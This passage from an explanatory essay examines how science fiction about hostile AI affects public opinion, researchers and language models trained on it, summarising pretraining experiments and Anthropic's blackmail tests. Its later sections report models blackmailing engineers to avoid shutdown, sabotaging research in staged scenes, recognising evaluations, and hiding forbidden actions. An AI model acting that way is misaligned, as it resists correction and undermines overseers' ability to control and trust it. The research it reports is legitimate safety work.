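The reminder result is better evidence than the viewing-habits result, because the researchers decided who got the reminder, whereas viewers chose their own films. It suggests that fans draw on what they have watched, though it applies to a small part of the sample. The link between watching many films and opposing the weapons has at least three possible explanations: the films make people wary, wary people enjoy the films, or something else causes both.

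An invented example shows how large an effect the third explanation could produce. Suppose 100 people follow technology closely and another 100 don't. In the first group, 80 people watch a lot of science fiction, while in the second only 20 do. The share who oppose the weapons is 60% in the first group and 30% in the second, and within each group it is the same however much science fiction people watch.

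| | Heavy viewers opposed | Light viewers opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow technology | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Don't follow technology | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Everyone | 54 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

Heavy viewers are 18 percentage points more likely to oppose the weapons, although no film has changed anybody's mind. A researcher who had asked about interest in technology could correct for it, but heavy viewers might also differ in ways that nobody thought to ask about.

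Surveys have found links in different directions. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a nationally representative online panel in the United States and found that people who watched more science fiction tended to support AI more. This is compatible with Young and Carpenter's findings, since someone can like AI in general and still object to arming it, but it counts against the view that the genre simply spreads fear.

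Reviews of the research disagree too. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) examined nine studies published between 2011 and 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals increase public fear and distrust of AI. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, found that these representations influence ordinary people in complicated ways that depend heavily on context. The second conclusion fits the two American surveys better.

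Asking people whether fiction shaped their views of AI doesn't help much, because people are often wrong about where their opinions came from. One person interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* said, "Because of sci-fi movies I have a fear of AI, maybe this." The "maybe" is reasonable, since this person could be overestimating the influence of films. The Budapest students who denied any influence and then talked about films may have underestimated it.

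A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to watch a particular film. Psychologists have done this with a full-length film about a humanoid robot, and its viewers ended up with a clearer idea of what such robots are than people who had watched something else. But this kind of experiment measures only the effect of one viewing. Most adults in rich countries have been hearing about hostile machines since childhood, and researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without these stories.

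### What is in the stories

Studies of the stories themselves are more reliable, as long as they only describe what the stories contain. In December 2018, the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, published a well-known overview, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists, policymakers and others. The participants focused mainly on the English-speaking West, and the report is not presented as a systematic review.

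The report found that popular stories usually give AI a human body and predict either paradise or disaster. One study presented at the workshops analyzed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control and loss of control were recurring themes in films about AI. The report also notes exceptions, including the computer in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Chiang's digients. It adds that in Japan the usual picture of an intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly robot cat.

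Workshop participants offered practical explanations for the narrow range. Film and television need bodies on screen, and a human actor is the easiest way to provide one. Studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. A perfect world also makes a dull plot because nothing goes wrong.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the Leverhulme Centre sorted the contents more closely in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and arranged what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. They argue that control decides which of the two people feel. The stories already discussed here include an example of each pair:

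| Hope | Fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer life | Losing one's identity | GLaDOS, made from Caroline's mind |
| A life without work | Becoming useless | "With Folded Hands" |
| Having one's desires met | People no longer needing each other | The buyers of sexual companions in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* |
| Power over others | The machine turning on its owners | *Colossus* |

A later survey, *Scary Robots*, measured reactions to all eight ideas among members of the UK public. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. The other two hopes worried people more than they excited them, so the anxiety was not just about machines rebelling. People also felt that they had no control over how AI developed, and many blamed the power of companies or governments. People could be anxious about AI for that reason without ever having seen a film about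 it.

In another Cambridge study, *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues counted the makers of AI in films. They began with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. AI appeared in 142 of them, and 86 of those showed or mentioned a total of 116 makers. The researchers classed 107 makers as male, including male robots and aliens and companies run by men, and nine as female. One of the nine is an emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie*. The earliest female maker is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers*, from 1997.

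The researchers classed 38 of the makers as geniuses, and 37 of these were male. In 19 films, a man makes a humanlike AI to fulfil a private wish, such as replacing a person he has lost or creating an ideal lover. Gabe would fit this pattern, but his working arrangements are less typical because the geniuses in these films often have an employer. A company made the AI in 32 of the 86 films, and the military did in 10.

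Women make up 22% of AI professionals but only 8% of the makers in these films. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a century of films against a recent workforce, and the first 77 years had no female makers. Comparing that workforce with recent films would better show whether women are still underrepresented on screen.

Counting portrayals can't show how they affect audiences. Cave and colleagues suggest that the many male geniuses in films may discourage women from working in AI, and they cite other research in which women were less interested in fields that emphasise brilliance. But their film study involved no viewers. Its categories also can't show whether a film presents a character favourably. Tony Stark in *Iron Man* and Nathan Bateman in *Ex Machina* are both geniuses, but Stark is a hero, while Bateman is a violent recluse who abuses the female robots he builds, and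 few viewers would want to be like him. Similarly, we can learn a good deal about what studios like to make from the number of films with murderous computers, but very little about how frightened their audiences are.

### Researchers, writers and executives

AI researchers mostly describe fiction's influence as indirect. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 researchers in the United Kingdom for a pilot study, published in full as *What AI researchers read* and summarised in Dillon's *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (2022). They found that literature played a part in what researchers chose to study, why they entered the field, and how they formed a community, explained their work, thought about ethics and imagined the future.

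One researcher said that Asimov's robot stories were a key reason she wanted to become an expert in robots that think. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made another researcher's team consider a cooler interface, though it wasn't the source of the team's ideas. A third, who works on computers and emotion, thought that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of people. A major AI centre named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that such a shared reading list, with books mostly by white British and American men, could make other people feel that the field isn't for them.

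The interviews are good evidence of how these 20 people saw their own careers, but they don't show that someone who had never read Asimov would have built different robots. Dillon is sceptical of the popular idea that engineers take inventions straight from novels. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, not in a story.

In Web of Stories' *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, an interview recorded in 2011, Marvin Minsky says that he read very little except science and science fiction. Other novels seemed all the same to him, with uninteresting people who make a mistake and then either recover or die. He lists Asimov, Heinlein and Clarke as friends, but not James Hogan, and says that Clarke lived for a time on the third floor of his house. Dillon reports that one of Clarke's stories led Minsky to spend six months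 with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, trying without success to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

Researchers also influenced writers. Minsky and the British mathematician I. J. Good both advised on *2001*, and in Clarke's novel they help make HAL possible by discovering in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. Good was one of the first scientists to write seriously about losing control of AI. In 1965, three years before the film, he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would be safe only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it curious that this point came up so seldom outside science fiction.

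Technology executives tend to name more cheerful books. According to Nautilus, Jeff Bezos cites Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs called Minds help run a utopia, and Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after starships from the same series. Sergey Brin of Google has chosen *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's novel about hackers and computer viruses. These choices are weak evidence of influence, since executives have good reasons to name inspiring books in public, but they suggest that the people who fund AI have also read stories in which AI is not hostile.

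In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics. She finds this "slightly terrifying" because Asimov invented the laws to make stories work. But referring to the laws doesn't mean adopting them, and an author might well mention them to explain why they wouldn't be enough.

### Do the stories mislead people?

Critics have complained since at least Donald Byrd's 1981 article that fiction gives people the wrong idea of AI. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought science fiction shaped public perception more than anything else did, and named *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Even so, one conceded that the fear of machines taking over might be legitimate "to some extent".

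Some critics say that stories of machines destroying humanity, and scientists' warnings about that danger, distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking such dangers seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments that tested whether such narratives draw concern away from present harms. The experiments involved a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then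 rated how likely and how serious various outcomes were.

The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

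The experiments used headlines rather than films, but they answer most of the charge that talk of doom crowds out other concerns about AI in people's minds. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. The experiments didn't test whether doom crowds out other concerns in newspapers and government research budgets, where space and money are limited. Researchers would have to study editors and officials to find that out.

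Critics also say that stories make machines seem human, which could lead people to trust them too much or expect human motives from them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a milder version of this effect by changing only the wording of articles. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans to read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers kept 815 responses after excluding people who had not read carefully enough.

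The human-like wording made little or no difference to whom people blamed for harm, whether they expected to lose control of AI, or how they judged its effect on society. A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Their views changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. What a text claims about AI apparently affects readers much more than human-like wording does. But a few phrases in an article are a mild treatment compared with two hours of HAL's voice, and Hou and colleagues do not rule out an effect from years of such language.

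HAL, whom Szczerbakiewicz reads as a hostile AI assistant, resembles current AI more than the Terminator does, because he has no human body and deals with people mainly by talking to them. But comparing current AI to HAL can mislead people into expecting a single mind with a secret plan, which the Hugging Face agents did not have.

People who defend the genre point out how early it raised questions about AI. Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) says that writers and film-makers were exploring today's debates about what counts as intelligence or consciousness long before ChatGPT. Good's 1965 remark supports this defence better, because he was a scientist who found the idea of losing control in fiction and then gave reasons for it that didn't depend on any plot.

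Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a familiar film plot. Engagious saw something similar in its focus groups. In July 2026, it supported the idea of catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in and admitted that it sounded like a Hollywood film. It reports that the change made the argument much more persuasive and that many people were horrified. Engagious gives no sample size and was looking for messages that would win support for regulation. It also changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the break-in may not explain all of the improvement.

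## Do these stories affect AI models trained on them?

Training text about AI can change how a language model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models trained from scratch chose better actions in a test when they were given examples of well-behaved AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on stories about admirable AIs, among other material, made Anthropic's Claude models less likely to blackmail people in invented scenes. Neither study separated the harm done by science fiction from the effect of news, research papers and essays that also describe AI going wrong, so nobody knows how much the fiction contributes.

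### How a story could shape a model

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, within acceptable limits. In a 2025 essay, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that writing about misaligned AI helps produce it. Tice and colleagues took the term from him and also credit earlier or related essays, the oldest from 2022, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and two writers who use the names Janus and nostalgebraist.

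The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. Developers train a model to predict an enormous amount of text. To predict what a character will do next, the model has to learn how characters of that kind usually behave, and some of them are computers in science fiction.
2. Further training gives the model one part to play, that of a helpful AI assistant.
3. Somebody puts the assistant in a situation unlike any in that further training, so it has little to go on except what it learned earlier about AIs.
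4. If the situation looks like the opening of a story about a threatened computer, the model may continue the story in the usual way, and the computer resists.

A model could get through all four steps without wanting to survive. It would only need to have learned what usually happens next.

In February 2026, Anthropic published its "persona selection model", which holds that a model first learns to imitate many characters, including fictional robots, and that later training picks out one of them and refines it. In one of its examples, a version of Claude promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic's staff in person and described the blazer and tie it would wear, although Anthropic had not trained it to think it owned a blazer. Geo News' *Anthropic unveils ‘persona selection model’* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants developers to create better AI role models because models learn from characters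 in this way.

There is also some evidence that a model can leave its assistant character, as the third step requires. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out* describes an experiment in which researchers gave three open-weight models 275 roles and measured how far each role moved them from their usual assistant character. The models stayed in character while helping with code, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. None of the three was among the most capable models, and a model that drifts from its assistant character doesn't necessarily become more like HAL.

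In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said his own idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

### Good and bad examples

To test the idea, Tice and colleagues trained several models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. They trained each one on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as much text as four million novels.

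One version was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of short documents that other AI models had written for the experiment. These documents made up about 1% of the total and were written as news articles, research papers, lectures, science-fiction passages and film plots. The third version's documents described AIs behaving badly, while the fourth's described AIs that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

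The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether the lesson carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

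The percentages below show how often each model chose the bad action. The last column shows the results after all four versions received the same further training as assistants.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Other questions | Questions with matching documents, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
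| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and most of it remained after the further training. They also helped in situations the documents hadn't covered.

The table is weaker evidence against bad examples than it first appears. A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so a model with no leaning could score 51%. The increase also didn't carry over to the other questions. After further training, the version with bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

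But the timing of the bad examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the initial training, the model chose the bad action 74% of the time, well above chance. After further training it still did so 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. So text about badly behaved AI can do lasting harm, at least if a model is trained on a lot of it late in its initial training.

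Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. To see how that can happen, suppose 100 passages describe someone about to switch off a computer, and the computer resists in 60 of them. A model that merely imitated these passages would resist 60% of the time. Removing half of the 60 would lower that to 30 out of 70, or 43%. Instead adding 200 passages in which the computer accepts being switched off would lower it to 60 out of 300, or 20%. A real model's behavior doesn't follow passage counts this directly, but Tice and colleagues did supply about 2,800 good examples for each matching question.

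Another explanation they offer is that many of the good examples show an AI considering the bad action and deciding against it, while a model that has read almost nothing about AI in dangerous situations has no such reasoning to draw on.

The models only had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well for hours with access to somebody's files. They were too weak for a more realistic test. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. They also tested two ordinary open models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time after their own further training. The model with good examples chose it 13% of the time, so conventional training can do nearly as well on this test.

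### Did the fiction matter?

The filter removed both fiction and nonfiction about AI, and the added documents also included both. The main results therefore apply to writing about AI in general, not to novels and films in particular. Many of the test questions came from warnings about AI, including the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI has to decide whom its successor will obey.

Tice and colleagues ran a smaller test using only fiction about good characters. They took models trained on filtered text and trained them further on two sets of stories. One had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose only name was an artificial marker. Both sets did much worse than the documents in the main experiment.

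The researchers suggest several reasons for this result. Much of fiction is scenery, plot and other characters. A story set on a Mississippi raft also has little in common with a laboratory where an AI is designing its successor, and a small model may be unable to apply the lesson from one to the other. The documents in the main experiment, by contrast, closely resembled the test questions. The result makes it less likely that a model absorbs the morals of any AI character it reads about. It doesn't show that hostile characters are harmless, because the researchers never added a set of stories about them alone.

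### The blackmail tests

The best-known examples of models acting like fictional computers come from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. The tests placed models from many developers in invented ethical dilemmas where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing something plainly wrong. In the most widely discussed dilemma, models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

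Anthropic first suspected two main causes of this behaviour. Its later training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have come from the original training on text and the later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now believes the second cause is largely responsible. Nearly all the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user. In the tests, the model worked on its own and used software tools, and the good behaviour it had learned in conversation didn't reliably carry over.

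Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the instructions as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and fell back on its expectations of how an AI in such a story would act. They write that it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction, though they didn't trace the behaviour to any particular texts.

Researchers tested part of this explanation by changing the AI's name in a scene about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude. Later training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and it apparently applied less of that training to an AI with an unfamiliar name. But it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the change of character can't be the whole explanation.

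### Teaching Claude to behave

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, kept only the responses in which the AI did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. Training on new responses in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice worked far better.

The best training material was less like the test. In it, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, and the AI is never in danger and has nothing to gain. For instance, an electricity company's security expert asks how far an automatic defence system should be allowed to act without human approval.

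| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in three kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More cases with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice produced the same result with one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

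The advice also improved the model's results on a broader set of tests that didn't resemble the training material. Training on cases like the original test did not do this reliably. It mostly taught the model to pass that test, which is harmful if developers then take the result as a sign that the model is safe.

To test the stories, the researchers took a model that had not yet learned to be an assistant and trained it on fiction about AIs that live up to Claude's constitution. The stories were not about blackmail. Even a small collection, about as long as a hundred novels, clearly reduced misbehaviour. A much larger collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a different starting model and from the blackmail test alone, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table.

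Some of the later stories describe a character's thoughts as it deals with criticism, sets limits or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues chose these themes because a model's idea of a character draws heavily on human psychology. They admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

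These results are more encouraging for fiction than those of the *Huckleberry Finn* experiment. Anthropic used more capable models, and its stories were written with reference to the constitution, so each story focuses on how the AI acts and why. Either difference could explain the better outcome.

### Other explanations

A model might blackmail somebody because its developers have repeatedly rewarded it for finishing tasks, and being shut down would prevent it from finishing. To check whether later training caused the problem, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. All four improved, and the versions trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead of the others.

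This is good evidence that Anthropic's safety exercises don't teach blackmail, but much weaker evidence about the effects of rewarding a model for finishing tasks, because the researchers used only exercises designed to make the model harmless. A developer who rewards a model for solving thousands of hard programming problems may get a different result, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

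Alternatively, the tests may be so artificial that they mainly measure how a model behaves in a staged scene. The scene about cancer research is equally artificial whatever the AI is called, so artificiality alone can't explain why changing the name made such a difference. It could still explain why the rates were so high to begin with.

Artificial scenes can also make a model look better than it is. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score in Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour, but it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic had also trained the model on cases like the blackmail test, which is another reason to distrust the score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that tests can also make models look worse. Models that paid a lot of attention to how someone might be testing them respected warnings more often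 in real use than in comparable tests. To find out how much the staging matters, developers have to compare tests with real use, as OpenAI did, because more tests of the same kind would have the same fault.

Anthropic's preferred explanation, that the model had too little alignment training of the right kind, has the most direct support. Besides the advice experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, varied the background instructions, and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Misbehaviour in the blackmail tests and similar ones then fell faster during training. These changes shouldn't have helped if the model had lacked only good stories.

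Both explanations could be true. A lack of suitable training would explain why the model fell back on older habits, and the influence of stories would explain where it got them. But the model could also have learned blackmail from novels, newspapers and court reports, which describe many people who use a secret to save their jobs. Stories about well-behaved AI might reduce blackmail wherever the model learned it, so the success of Anthropic's stories doesn't show that the model learned it from fiction about AI. Neither group ran a better experiment, which would train two otherwise identical models, one with fiction about hostile AI and one without it, and keep all the factual writing and accounts of human blackmail in both.

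Separate evidence supports the more general claim that a model's early training documents affect what it learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. The earlier documents apparently helped determine how each model interpreted the later examples.

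It is less clear how far these effects extend. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside its models, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey lists attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems. Kutasov and colleagues had seen a smaller sign of the same problem when a model that had read about the constitution gave one answer about what Claude believed and another about what it believed itself.

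### Filter the stories, add better ones, or leave them alone

Filtering can remove a lot of training data. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged more than 9% of the main training text. The resulting model averaged 48% instead of 49% on general tests of ability, but those tests didn't measure what it no longer knew about AI. A model that has never read about HAL would be a poor assistant for a film critic or a safety researcher. After the models were trained as assistants, filtering lowered the rate of bad answers only from 35% to 31%.

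Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing a few kinds of text, such as detailed descriptions of how its reasoning is monitored, which could help a model work out when developers are watching. For most other material, they would rather add good examples and perhaps put the bad ones in a more helpful context.

A developer can add good examples without starting training again, because adding them in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After further training, the model given the late examples chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model given examples throughout. The late examples totaled 500 million tokens, or about 3,750 novels, which AI models can write. Adding the examples lowered average scores across seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, though Tice and colleagues hope that a better mixture would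 reduce this loss.

The harder question is who decides what a good AI character is like, since the same method would work for a developer or government that wanted an assistant with bad values. The results from both groups support using characters who face a temptation and explain why they resist it, so stories in which nothing goes wrong may not be much use.

A model loses no knowledge or ability if its training text is left unchanged, and OLMo's scores suggest that ordinary later training can correct much of the stories' effect. The risk is that the model will revert to worse behavior in a situation that its later training didn't cover. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is instead improving its early training text as part of its work on alignment.

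Some people have concluded instead that authors should stop publishing stories and warnings about hostile AI, or at least keep them away from the programs that collect training text. Writers and their readers would lose a way of thinking about the danger, and the effect on AI models would be very small. A 100,000-word novel would be about one four-millionth of the text that even Tice and colleagues' small models were trained on. Developers choose the training text and can leave a novel out without asking anyone not to write it.
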